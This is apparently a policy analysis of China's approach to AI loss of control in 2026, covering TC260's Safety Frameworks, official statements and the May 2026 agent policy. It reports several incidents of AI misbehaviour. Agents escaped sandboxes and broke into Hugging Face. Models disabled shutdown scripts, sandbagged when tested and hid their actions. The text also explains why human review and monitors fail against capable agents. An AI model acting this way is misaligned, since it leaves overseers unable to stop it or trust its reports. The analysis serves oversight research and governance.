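The American government was alarmed too. *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article from July 2026, reports that the White House set up what amounts to compulsory approval for frontier models because of what Mythos might do to computer networks. The two governments' alarm does not show that Mythos beats the best human hackers at their most difficult work, since a model could cause such alarm just by being cheap and fast. But speed counts towards a model's level of ability, so there is a strong case that Mythos exceeds humans at finding flaws.

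Wang said at the same press conference that small changes in the input can make the technology produce wrong results, and that its faults are difficult to trace and correct. According to Wang, this severely constrains the large-scale use of AI where safety requirements are strict and the tolerance for errors is low. Regulators therefore have to deal with models' unreliability in running systems as well as their skill at breaking into them.

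The gap between Chinese and American models is harder to establish. According to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models on an index by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis as of 10 March 2026. That figure is now old for this field, and it counts models rather than measuring the gap between the best Chinese model and the best American one. An index that averages many tests can also hide a large lead or lag in a single area.

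Researchers at Chinese laboratories say they trail the Americans by months or more, according to Mint (2026). Yu is more optimistic, writing that leading Chinese teams can often catch up or overtake on key technologies within one or two iteration cycles, and that the cycle for top models has shrunk from months to weeks. Taken literally, this implies a lag of a few weeks or perhaps a couple of months. The researchers' estimate deserves more weight because they know their own models better and Yu was writing to encourage officials.

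In August 2026, Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, said it had built a model equivalent to Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Anthropic had released Mythos earlier that year, and Beijing had pressed Chinese companies to match it. In June, Z.AI co-founder Tang Jie had predicted that China would have an equivalent model before the end of the year. If Z.AI's claim is true, the lag in this area was less than eight months. However, this is the company's own claim, and matching a model released earlier in the year doesn't mean Z.AI has matched what Anthropic has in its laboratory now.

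Chinese models have shown some of the same troubling behaviour. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. A model can also be the most useful one for a task without being the strongest. After escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the company used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because American models with tighter restrictions had proved less helpful.

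The lag behind American models has one advantage for Chinese regulators, because it gives them time to prepare. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the reporters that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things than their Chinese counterparts do. When an American model shows a new and dangerous ability, Beijing can expect a domestic equivalent some months later. If Chinese developers narrow the gap, regulators will have less time to prepare and their job will be harder.

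### Why human review fails first where the system is strongest

People usually supervise an AI system by reviewing its proposals and approving or rejecting them. They recognise mistakes largely by comparing a proposal with what they would have done themselves, which works well as long as they are at least as good as the system. When AlphaGo played the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first suspected an error, but the move was excellent. An equally strange bad move would have looked much the same to them. When a system is better than its reviewers, both its best work and its worst mistakes can look odd to them, and they have to guess or trust the system.

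The system's uneven abilities make this problem worse. A reviewer will keep catching blunders in areas where the system is weak, which gives the impression that review works. But catching those blunders is poor evidence that the reviewer can catch errors in areas where the system is more capable than the reviewer.

People can still check some of a system's claims in areas where it exceeds them, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a small, well-understood program check every step, however unfamiliar the idea behind it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. Similarly, if a model says it has found a way to break into a program, a tester can try the method on a copy. But if the model reports that a program has no serious flaws, no comparable test exists,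 because a tester would have to search for unreported flaws without the model's skill.

The number of agents can also make oversight difficult, even when they are no more capable than people. Yu looks forward to businesses in which a few people supervise hundreds or thousands of agents and do the work of teams of dozens or even more than a hundred. He presents this as a gain in productivity, which it may be. As a hypothetical example, suppose one person supervises 500 agents and each takes one action a minute. Together, the agents take 240,000 actions in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action can check 2,880 of them in that time, or 1.2 per cent.

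A reviewer also cannot assume that a system's mistakes are accidental. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an industry-ministry centre for cyberspace security, writes in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* (2026), an essay in *Guangming Daily*, that models may disguise their behaviour when they detect signs that they are being trained or observed. He adds that a habit of exploiting loopholes in the reward can grow into exploiting the supervision itself. He also worries about systems that adjust their persuasion to each person during an interaction. His concern is the public's ability to judge what is true, but reviewers can be persuaded too. A system with superior powers of persuasion could therefore weaken human review in every area, including those in which the reviewer knows more than it does.

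### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Its reviewer catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions in a field she knows well, so she misses 1. In a field where the agent is far more capable than she is, she catches 30 per cent and misses 7.

Her records would give the opposite impression, because they show nine harmful actions in the familiar field and only three in the unfamiliar one. A manager who read only these records would conclude that the agent was three times as safe in the unfamiliar field, where review was failing.

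An obvious remedy is a second check. Suppose that it also catches 30 per cent of harmful actions. If its errors are independent of the reviewer's, it is as likely to catch an action that she missed as one that she caught. It then stops 30 per cent of the remaining 7, or 2.1 on average, and leaves 4.9. If it has exactly the same blind spots as she does, it stops the same 3 actions again and leaves all 7. In general, the number of harmful actions that get through is

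H × (1 − a) × (1 − b),

where H is the number of harmful actions, a is the share that the first check catches, and b is the share that the second check catches among those the first one missed. A check's overall success rate can be a poor guide to b, as the third row below shows.

| Second check, after a reviewer who catches 3 of 10 | Harmful actions still missed |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Catches 30 per cent, with independent errors | 4.9 |
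| Catches 40 per cent, including everything the reviewer caught | 6 |
| Catches 30 per cent, exactly the same actions as the reviewer | 7 |

The check that catches 40 per cent is better on its own than the independent check that catches 30 per cent, but the independent check adds more when combined with this reviewer.

Even independent checks improve detection slowly when each is weak. It would take seven checks that each catch 30 per cent of harmful actions, counting the reviewer, to outperform a single reviewer who catches 90 per cent. More checks also raise more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990 harmless actions, the reviewer alone raises about 50 false alarms along with her 3 correct ones, and adding a second independent check brings the false alarms to about 97. People who have to deal with so many will be tempted to approve actions without checking them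 properly.

Truly independent checks are also hard to get. Two engineers with the same training will tend to overlook the same things, and a monitoring model built from the same base as the agent may have the same weaknesses. A second check is more likely to catch what the first one missed if it works differently. One example is a simple program that blocks every payment above a fixed sum, whatever reasons the agent gives.

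### What oversight must supply

Fan argues that society should admit only an AGI whose actions people can observe, trace to a cause and constrain. In his view, the ability of those governing AGI to understand it and intervene must grow in step with its capability. He rejects building the system first and adding guardrails later, because an attacker needs only one path that the defender failed to cover. This standard is demanding and sound as far as it goes, but it puts most of the burden on the system's design, and someone still has to check that the design works. When a system exceeds humans in only some areas, the people checking it face five demands.

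1. Overseers must know what a system can do before its release. When abilities are uneven, a poor result in one area says little about the next, so testers have to examine each dangerous area separately. One of the ChinaTalk writers observed in July that the Chinese government did not seem to monitor new models for cyber or biological capabilities, and that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had come out without visible scrutiny. The same writer thought that developers, who talk to regulators informally, would probably seek quiet approval for a really dangerous model. From outside, quiet approval looks just like no check at all, so the observation is weak evidence of what officials know. If a company publishes a model's weights, a mistake at this stage is permanent, because nobody can recall the copies.

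2. They must have a way to judge work that they could not have done. Formal proofs and trial runs provide one for some tasks. For many others, such as a long-term business strategy or a clean bill of health for a million lines of code, nothing so convenient exists, and researchers are still looking for methods that let weaker overseers judge stronger systems. Wang's remark that AI decisions are hard to verify is an official acknowledgement of the difficulty. Until such methods are reliable, overseers have to lean more heavily on controls that do not require them to understand the work.

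3. They must limit what the system may touch. AlphaGo was harmless because it had access only to a board. OpenClaw, an agent program that became popular in China early in 2026 under the nickname "crayfish", can run commands on its user's computer and reach files and tools across networks. Yu lists unclear limits on its permissions among the risks it exposed. There is a real cost to such limits, since an agent that can touch very little is not much use. They are also weakest against one particular kind of superiority. A sandbox is itself software, and a model that excels at finding flaws in software may find one in the sandbox.

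4. They must be able to stop the system in time. The time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision must add up to less than the time before the harm becomes irreversible. The guidelines on agents that three Chinese agencies issued in May 2026 tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and give users the final decision, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Recovery matters because, as Fan points out, one wrong instruction can spread through connected business systems before anyone knows where it started. The user's final decision is worth less if a thousand agents need one every minute. Either the agents wait for the user, and most of the gain in speed disappears, or the user approves their actions without reading them. For fast systems, people probably have to set the stopping conditions in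 advance and let a simple mechanism apply them.

5. The overseer must be independent of the developer. The developer knows the system best and usually gains most from its release, so it has a motive to interpret doubtful results kindly. An outside body that relies on the developer's own tests will inherit their blind spots, much like the second check that catches the same three actions. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has advocated. Outlook India describes a system that relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Outside testing could provide independence if the testers had enough access and skill, but skill is scarce. Another ChinaTalk writer warned that everyone with the expertise to brief the Chinese government also has a stake in the AI race. Nor is a ministry automatically neutral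 because it is not a company. MIIT, for one, promotes the AI industry and co-signs the rules that govern it.

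## How official documents describe loss of control

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), is an everyday word that can also describe a skidding car or a spreading fire. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI and distinguishes two senses. In the first, a machine no longer works according to its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people can no longer operate and manage it. A factory robot that swings its arm the wrong way is out of control in the first sense, but not in the second if someone can still cut the power.

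Official documents often use 失控 ("loss of control") to describe malfunctions. The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. The latest Safety Framework uses 失控 for a single robot whose failure spreads through a warehouse fleet or a drone swarm.

Other passages go well beyond malfunctions and concern three different problems. The first is escape, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The second is misuse, in which the system obeys a criminal or someone working for a hostile state. The third is the Party's loss of control over information, when AI lets people produce or spread material faster than censors can deal with it.

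These problems need different remedies. Containment and an off switch help against escape, but do little to stop a forger who runs a model on his own computer. Content filters protect the Party's control of information, but a model that never discusses a banned subject may still break out of a test environment.

### The wording of the three Frameworks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, issued in September 2024, has one sentence on AI escaping human control, at the end of its list of risks. It says that as the technology develops, AI might acquire external resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try "to seize control from humans". The English text presents this simply as a risk. The Straits Times reports a more tentative wording, in which the drafters could not rule out such a future.

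Some of these steps are much easier to test for than others. External resources could be computing power, money or user accounts, and a tester can observe whether a model tries to get them. In self-replication, a model copies its files to another machine and runs there, so shutting down the original does not stop the copy. Seeking power is vaguer, and researchers have no accepted test for self-awareness.

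At least one writer in the Party's theory press rejects the idea of machine self-awareness. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a set of essays in a sister journal of *Qiushi*, argues that AI is a tool of production with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own, not "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. He warns that myths about it could lead to strategic misjudgement. This is a fair objection to the word "self-aware" but not to the rest of the sentence, because a program that copies itself to avoid deletion causes the same trouble whether or not it is conscious.

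The remedies in version 1.0 hardly match the danger. It offers two measures for the group of risks that includes a struggle for control: checking training data and outputs for discrimination, and equipping AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety with efficient emergency controls. The emergency controls might help, but only if the runaway system were in one of those areas.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to The Straits Times, it added that AI might undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. This matters for oversight because a sudden leap gives regulators less time than a gradual rise to notice trouble and respond, and earlier test results may be a poor guide to the system they now have to control.

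The new version also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert interpretation on the cyberspace regulator's website later described the principle as a guard against risks to human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose". This makes clear that the principle covers more than faulty robots. The interpretation is commentary and creates no duties, but the regulator chose to publish it.

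Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a CAC data centre, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, research institutes and companies among the bodies that helped to draft it. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise by themselves and improve recursively (自我递归提升). It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed human foresight and control.

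The preface describes self-improvement as a current trend and loss of control as an open question. State researchers have used "autonomous iteration" to mean ordinary reinforcement learning, but the word "recursive" makes it hard to read the preface as meaning only that. Still, the preface cites no measurement of the trend and no model that shows it.

Other changes in version 3.0 are less conspicuous. In 2024 the drafters promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding passage now also covers risks to human survival and development (人类生存发展). The drafters also call for research into common guidelines on catastrophic AI risks.

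| Version | Route to loss of control | How certain the drafters are | Guiding principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | A future possibility | None specifically on loss of control |
| 2.0 (2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first | A future possibility | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0 (2026) | Recursive self-improvement speeds up development | The trend is visible, its outcome open | The same principle, with agents' behaviour as a prominent risk |

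### The three classes of risk

In version 1.0, TC260 divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its application. It put the sentence on seizing control in the application class, among ethical risks, after discrimination and upheavals in employment, fertility and education. This placement was odd, because an AI seizing power is not really an example of someone misapplying the technology.

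Version 3.0 has three classes:

1. Inherent risks (内生) come from defects in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the environment in which AI runs. A medical model that invents a dose is an example.
2. Application risks (应用) arise when people use AI wrongly, excessively or maliciously, as when a fraudster uses the same model to forge prescriptions.
3. Secondary risks (衍生, also translated as "derivative") are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. Doctors might rely on the model for so long that they lose the ability to diagnose.

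TC260 includes escape from human control in its definition of secondary risks, as the most extreme possibility, but it puts much of the behaviour that could lead to it in the other two classes. It lists models that break rules to complete a task among inherent risks, alongside hallucination. Such a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's commands.

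A box beside this list gives examples from industry reports, without naming the models. Some models refused to stop after a shutdown command and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real external systems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour poses new problems for controlling and interrupting AI, and for trusting safety test results.

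TC260 classes agents that start cyberattacks on their own as an application risk, or risk of use, although no user has asked for an attack. It describes an agent that begins with a legitimate task, oversteps its rules and forms an intention to attack along the way. In a severe case, this could cause a large-scale security incident without warning.

How a risk is classified matters because the technical countermeasures are divided into the same classes. The countermeasures for secondary risks take up about one page of the Chinese text, compared with about three for application risks. Classifying deception as a model defect is sensible because it directs the problem to the developers who can test for it. But a single incident can involve all three classes. For example, a model could hide an ability during testing, use it to attack an outside network and then resist shutdown. If separate teams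 handle each part, someone still has to consider the whole sequence. Version 3.0's appendices on agents and on risk grades are closer to working instructions than these lists of countermeasures are.

### What Xi and his officials have said

In April 2025, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, and the Five-Year Plan repeats this call. The same measures would apply equally well to floods or epidemics. They show that Xi expected AI to cause emergencies, but do not specify which kind. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT wrote in *Qiushi* that Xi had led two Politburo study sessions on AI, and concluded from them that faster AI development was a strategic question for China.

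Xi was somewhat more specific at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He asked for close attention to intrinsic and derivative risks, according to The Straits Times, and said that AI should "always remain under human control". "Intrinsic" and "derivative" appear to match the Framework's inherent and secondary classes of risk.

He also asked the audience four questions, which officials now call the "questions of the era". Zhong Yan (2026) repeats them in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the *Qiushi* website. How should people live with machines that begin to think? How can they ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions? How can governance keep up when technology challenges ethics? How can everyone benefit when the gap between rich and poor countries grows? Only the first two questions have much to do with control. Of the four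 proposals that followed, the first was about openness and innovation, and the second was about risk awareness and keeping AI safe and controllable.

Other documents soon drew on the speech. The preface to version 3.0 opens with a sentence quoted verbatim from it and presents the Framework as part of the search for answers to the four questions. The principle on preventing loss of control ends with Xi's demand for human control, immediately after a call to prevent abuse and malicious use. Because the same sentence covers both escape and misuse, it is unclear which worries the drafters more.

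Wang Lihong of the CAC was much clearer on 1 September. Wang referred to models that had already broken out of their sandboxes and entered real systems, which is escape in the strict sense. The warning about AI's skill at finding software flaws also covers misuse, since either a criminal or an uncontrolled agent can use that skill.

Twelve days later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. His main concern, by contrast, was adversaries' abuse of AI, which he warned could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to NDTV Profit. He described hostile forces using deepfakes, generated text and social media bots to invent political rumours and stir up social divisions. He also said foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to collect state data, trade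 secrets and personal information.

Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a *New York Times* report, contrasts Chen's article with the American debate about AI that escapes control or threatens humanity. Chen called for more Party control over AI and stricter government supervision. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the *Times* that officials feared, among other things, that a fake announcement attributed to Xi could spread quickly and cause chaos. In that case, the AI would be doing what its user wanted rather than escaping control.

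Chen's job explains some of this emphasis, since his ministry hunts spies and protects the Party's rule. He also worried about a more technical kind of misuse, that AI had sharply lowered the skill and money needed for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Version 3.0 of the Framework, which describes models that disable shutdown scripts, appeared the next day under the guidance of the regulator that runs Chen's magazine. Neither text alone should be taken as Beijing's view of AI risk.

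Chinese newspapers also print the argument that misuse is the only real problem. In *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, a commentary for *Beijing Youth Daily*, Yu Yongjie (2026) concedes that some models have broken out of their restrictions in experiments, but argues that people choose the direction of research and decide whether to release such a model. In his view, the West is more anxious about AI because private capital controls it there, whereas China has a state strong enough to correct any force that harms society. His argument fits a company that knowingly releases a dangerous model better than it fits a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has decided to release it. Even a strong state would need a way to detect the escape before it could correct anything.

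### The Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion"

The starkest official language about AI escaping human control appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026 (issue 22). In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. Qing Yuan also wrote that during an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even pose a major risk to human survival. *Qiushi* gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan (青原), which may be a pen name.

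jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, translates 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion" but notes that some Chinese readers understand a looser "intelligence burst". The difference matters because "intelligence explosion" has a technical meaning. The British mathematician I. J. Good used it in 1965 for a machine that designs better machines, which then design better ones still. A burst could be any period of rapid progress.

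There are good reasons to be cautious about translating Qing Yuan's 爆发 as "explosion". The word is common for eruptions, epidemics and booms. Yang Jianlei, who wants to demystify AI, uses it for the boom in deep learning, with no reference to runaway machines. Chinese also has a more literal word for an explosion, 爆炸, which Qing Yuan did not use.

The rest of the article suggests that "intelligence explosion" is probably the better translation. Qing Yuan describes AI as a technology that can iterate by itself and claims that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution. In this account, abilities keep leaping ahead, and older methods of assessment cannot predict their limits. This is close to Good's idea, but Qing Yuan does not explicitly describe a chain of machines designing machines. The passage would be striking with either translation because it mentions divergent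 goals and human survival in the same sentence.

The sentence concludes a list of dangers that begins with deepfakes of politicians and goes on to automated attacks on water and power systems and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan then argues that such risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. The article argues for global governance and for the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, and it criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. Citing a threat to all humanity helps that case, but Qing Yuan may also believe the threat is real.

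The table sorts the main statements by the problem they concern.

| Statement | Problem it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Final risk in TC260's version 1.0 | Escape |
| Box on autonomous behaviour in TC260's version 3.0 | Escape |
| Principle on loss of control in version 3.0 | Escape and misuse |
| Xi, April 2025 | Too general to tell |
| Xi, July 2026 | Probably escape, though misuse also fits |
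| Wang Lihong, 1 September 2026 | Escape, then misuse |
| Chen Yixin, 13 September 2026 | The Party's control of information, and misuse |
| Yu Yongjie, 21 September 2026 | Misuse |
| Qing Yuan, 16 November 2026 | All three, with escape as the gravest |

### Does Beijing take escape seriously?

The claim that Beijing takes seriously the risk of AI escaping human control can mean that officials believe it might happen, or that they would give up something valuable to prevent it. Most of the evidence for the claim supports the first, weaker meaning.

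Warnings of escape have become frequent, appearing in every version of the Framework, in a CAC official's press conference and in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. Two days before Xi spoke in Shanghai, *Qiushi* published a commentary by Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a tool of humans"). Their writers borrow wording from each other and from Xi, so ten such texts may contain no more independent thought than one. But repetition is also how priorities spread through the Chinese bureaucracy.

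The increase in detail is harder to dismiss. In two years TC260 went from one speculative sentence to a list of behaviours that a laboratory can test for. Sceptics may reply that the drafters took their examples from industry reports, and the best-known recent incidents involved American companies. Chinese writers have used those incidents to criticise the United States. A commentary by Zhong Yan compares the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to an exam candidate who ransacks the teacher's office for the answers, and then blames American policy for putting too little emphasis on safety.

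Version 3.0 discusses the risks of open-source models, which Beijing promotes, as well as closed ones, so it is not simply a complaint about America. It criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety mechanisms, but it also admits that users can remove the safeguards of open-source models and that developers cannot repair every copy. Revising a list of risks after new incidents is also what a careful regulator would do, wherever the incidents happened.

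The speakers' rank is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Xi, who has the most authority, has been the least specific. The detailed accounts come from a standards committee and a CAC official, and the starkest prediction comes from an author whose position *Qiushi* does not disclose. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who wrote *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, considers the November article the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Its publication makes the subject respectable but does not commit any ministry to act.

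The strongest evidence against Beijing's sincerity is that all the detailed language on escape appears in non-binding documents. Under the main binding rules on chatbots, the legal trigger for a security assessment is influence over the public, so a model with dangerous technical skills but no public audience could fall outside it. Defenders of Beijing's sincerity can reply that those rules date from 2023, before models had broken into outside systems, and that the government has promised broader legislation. This explains why the rules began with content, but it becomes less convincing each year that the warnings grow and the legal trigger stays the same.

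Political security is also a high priority. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, treats China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the *New York Times* that Beijing approached AI safety as a matter of rivalry rather than a shared humanitarian mission.

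None of this rules out a sincere fear of escape. A ruling party that tolerates no rival has its own reasons to dislike a machine that seeks power, and surveillance built for politics might help detect a misbehaving agent early. But political control and preventing escape compete for testers' time, and success at one can give false comfort about the other. China's regulators are most experienced at checking the sentences an AI produces. Zhong Yan warns that even if every sentence is safe, the AI's final action may not be, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations in a way its designers never imagined.

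The last main objection is that China has made no official call to slow down. Version 3.0 makes innovation the first priority (第一要务), although its preface raises the question of whether AI will develop beyond human control. Zhong Yan insists that refusing to develop or use AI is by no means the answer to the risk. When American executives urged a slower pace in September, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", and NDTV Profit found no mention of their proposals in Chen's article.

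A government can fear an outcome and still decline to slow down, particularly if it is behind and suspects its rival would keep the lead. American executives have warned of catastrophe for years while building the models they warn about. Slowing down can be discussed publicly in China too. In the *People's Daily* interview from February, Zeng Yi said it was better to slow the pace a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. He doubted that today's method of training models on human feedback would work for superintelligence. But Zeng spoke as a scholar, and no government text has adopted his advice.

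Officials in Beijing probably believe that AI systems can escape control. The warnings come from several institutions, have grown more concrete as incidents have accumulated, and include an admission about the open models that China favours. There is much less evidence that the leadership would accept slower growth or a weaker position against the United States to prevent an escape. A binding rule that delayed a valuable Chinese model because of its behaviour in a sandbox would be better evidence of that willingness than another speech.

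## What keeping AI under human control requires in practice

Xi's demand that AI remain under human control does not specify what people must be able to do. Chinese texts describe four forms of control: people approve an action before it happens, supervise the system and intervene, make the final decision, or shut the system down. A product can offer one without the others. They also require different amounts of understanding from the person in charge, which matters once the system is more skilled than that person.

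### Four senses of human control

When an action needs approval, the system must wait for a person's answer before taking it. An agent that manages a company's servers, for example, might ask an engineer before it deletes a backup. Appendix 2 of the Safety Framework 3.0 calls for this only for high-risk operations. The engineer has to understand the proposed action well enough to judge it.

Supervision lets an AI agent act while a person or a monitoring program watches and can step in. The agent policy that the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued on 8 May 2026 relies heavily on it. TC260's principle on preventing loss of control also leans towards supervision, relying mainly on monitoring and emergency response. A supervisor doesn't need to understand every action but must be able to recognise when one is going wrong.

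The May policy also gives users the final decision, which means they have the right to overrule the agent. This right does not require the agent to wait for the user or the user to monitor the agent, so a user who has the right to overrule a payment could still learn about it a week after the agent makes it.

Shutdown stops the whole system, and the person ordering it only needs to know that something is wrong. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the American research institute MIRI, includes an official Chinese statement that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms that gave people the right to halt an AI system at any time. The security chapter of the May policy provides for blocking and product recalls but does not mention switching off a running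 agent.

### The agent policy of May 2026

The three agencies wrote a separate policy because AI agents combine high autonomy with extensive permissions. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named privacy leaks, unauthorised operations and "behavioral loss-of-control" as the resulting risks. The policy is a set of "implementation opinions", so it directs officials and creates no penalties for companies.

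The best-known passage of China's policy framework for AI agents calls for the development of tools to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a newsletter article, the passage appears under the heading "Improving the Agent Toolchain", in a chapter on technological foundations. The agencies set this as a research task, with no deadline or performance level, but press reports such as Outlook India's have made it sound stricter than it is.

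The four verbs describe successive chances to limit harm. If the server agent starts deleting log files it should keep, detection means that a monitor notices. Intervention might pause the agent or correct its instructions, blocking stops the next deletion from taking effect, and recovery restores the lost files from a copy. Recovery has the narrowest use because some harm, such as the leak of a customer list, cannot be undone.

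Under application risks, the agencies also ask for regular risk identification and early warning, and for people and machines to jointly review and intercept agents' actions. The range of actions that count as improper is very broad. The policy also calls for agents to respect "mainstream societal values" and warns against emotional dependence among children and old people. A developer could therefore work on part of the request by building a better content filter.

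The agencies distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, those that the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that it may make alone. Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within its authorisation. The agencies do not say which decisions belong in each group. Geopolitechs points out that ordinary product features now raise regulatory questions, such as whether an agent may pay a bill, delete files, email a customer or approve a loan.

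How useful these rights are depends on when the user is told. A user who learns in the morning that the agent restarted a server overnight has lost nothing. But if the agent deleted the only copy of a database, the user's right to make the final decision comes too late to save the data. Before an irreversible action, the agent therefore has to tell the user and wait for an answer, which amounts to requiring approval. The policy does not spell this out.

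The rights also depend on having a user. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists several recent incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, and notes that all of them happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. At that stage the only user is the developer. The policy's general principle of safety also covers research and development, but its specific rights suit a finished product.

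A user's consent may not be enough for an agent to enter someone else's system. Mondaq, a legal publisher, carries a lawyers' account of an unfair-competition case in which the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a defendant to stop distributing an open-source agent. The agent allegedly used low-level system permissions to bypass a chat platform's technical protections. According to the account, the court held that such an agent needs authorisation from the platform as well as from its user. The order is interim but, unlike the May policy, legally binding.

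The policy is stricter for sensitive sectors and key industries. The CAC and each sector's regulator are to decide where companies in those fields may use agents, and to apply filing, testing and recalls in line with existing law. For office work and entertainment, the agencies rely on self-assessment, reporting and platforms' own rules. An agent that manages servers could well get the lighter treatment at an online shop but probably wouldn't at a power company.

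Some of the policy's language about control promotes domestic operating systems and a Chinese agent industry, and has little to do with people restraining machines. PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that the policy appeared just over two weeks after Beijing blocked a foreign purchase of the agent company Manus.

### Appendix 2 and the life of an agent

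Version 3.0 of the Framework has a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said agents are getting new attention because what they do in a virtual space can now affect the physical world. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, a South Korean commentary, summarises the appendix as four requirements and compares them to how a company hires, authorises, supervises and dismisses an employee.

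Each agent must first have its own identity. If it uses an engineer's account, the records cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's, and nobody can lock out the agent without also locking out the engineer. TC260 also warns in the Framework that someone may steal an agent's credentials or impersonate it, or that a company may give it more authority than it needs.

Least privilege means that an agent gets only the access its task requires. In an example from Mondaq, an administrator's agent keeps server login keys in its memory, and an ordinary user persuades it to create an unauthorised account with them. The second part of the lawyers' guide, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, advises companies to limit permissions by task, time and context, and not to let an agent's helpers inherit all its powers. The law firm Han Kun writes in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）：AI治理* that a request to tidy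 up does not authorise a robot to enter every room in a house, even if it can open every door.

The appendix then requires a person to approve high-risk operations. The lawyers' guide suggests that payments, deletions, bulk exports, messages to outsiders and changes to permissions might need a second authorisation or a human to carry them out. This list is sensible advice from practitioners, and a company could reasonably draw up a different one.

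When a company retires an agent, it must withdraw the agent's credentials and stop any processes the agent left running, which is easy to forget. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Governance Framework for Identity* describes how an agent deployed for a three-month data migration can keep its database access indefinitely, because the company's procedure for removing accounts starts only when a human employee leaves. Occasional audits miss agents that exist only for a single task, and SC Media's *How to Govern AI Agents Using Non-Human Identity Principles* notes that these agents' credentials and permissions can outlast them.

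OhmyNews reads too much into the appendix when it concludes that China has redefined the agent as a member of the organisation instead of a tool. IT departments have long given ordinary programs separate accounts without considering them members of staff. The comparison with employees also leaves out an important difference, since the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit restrains a person but not software.

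### Standards and ethics review

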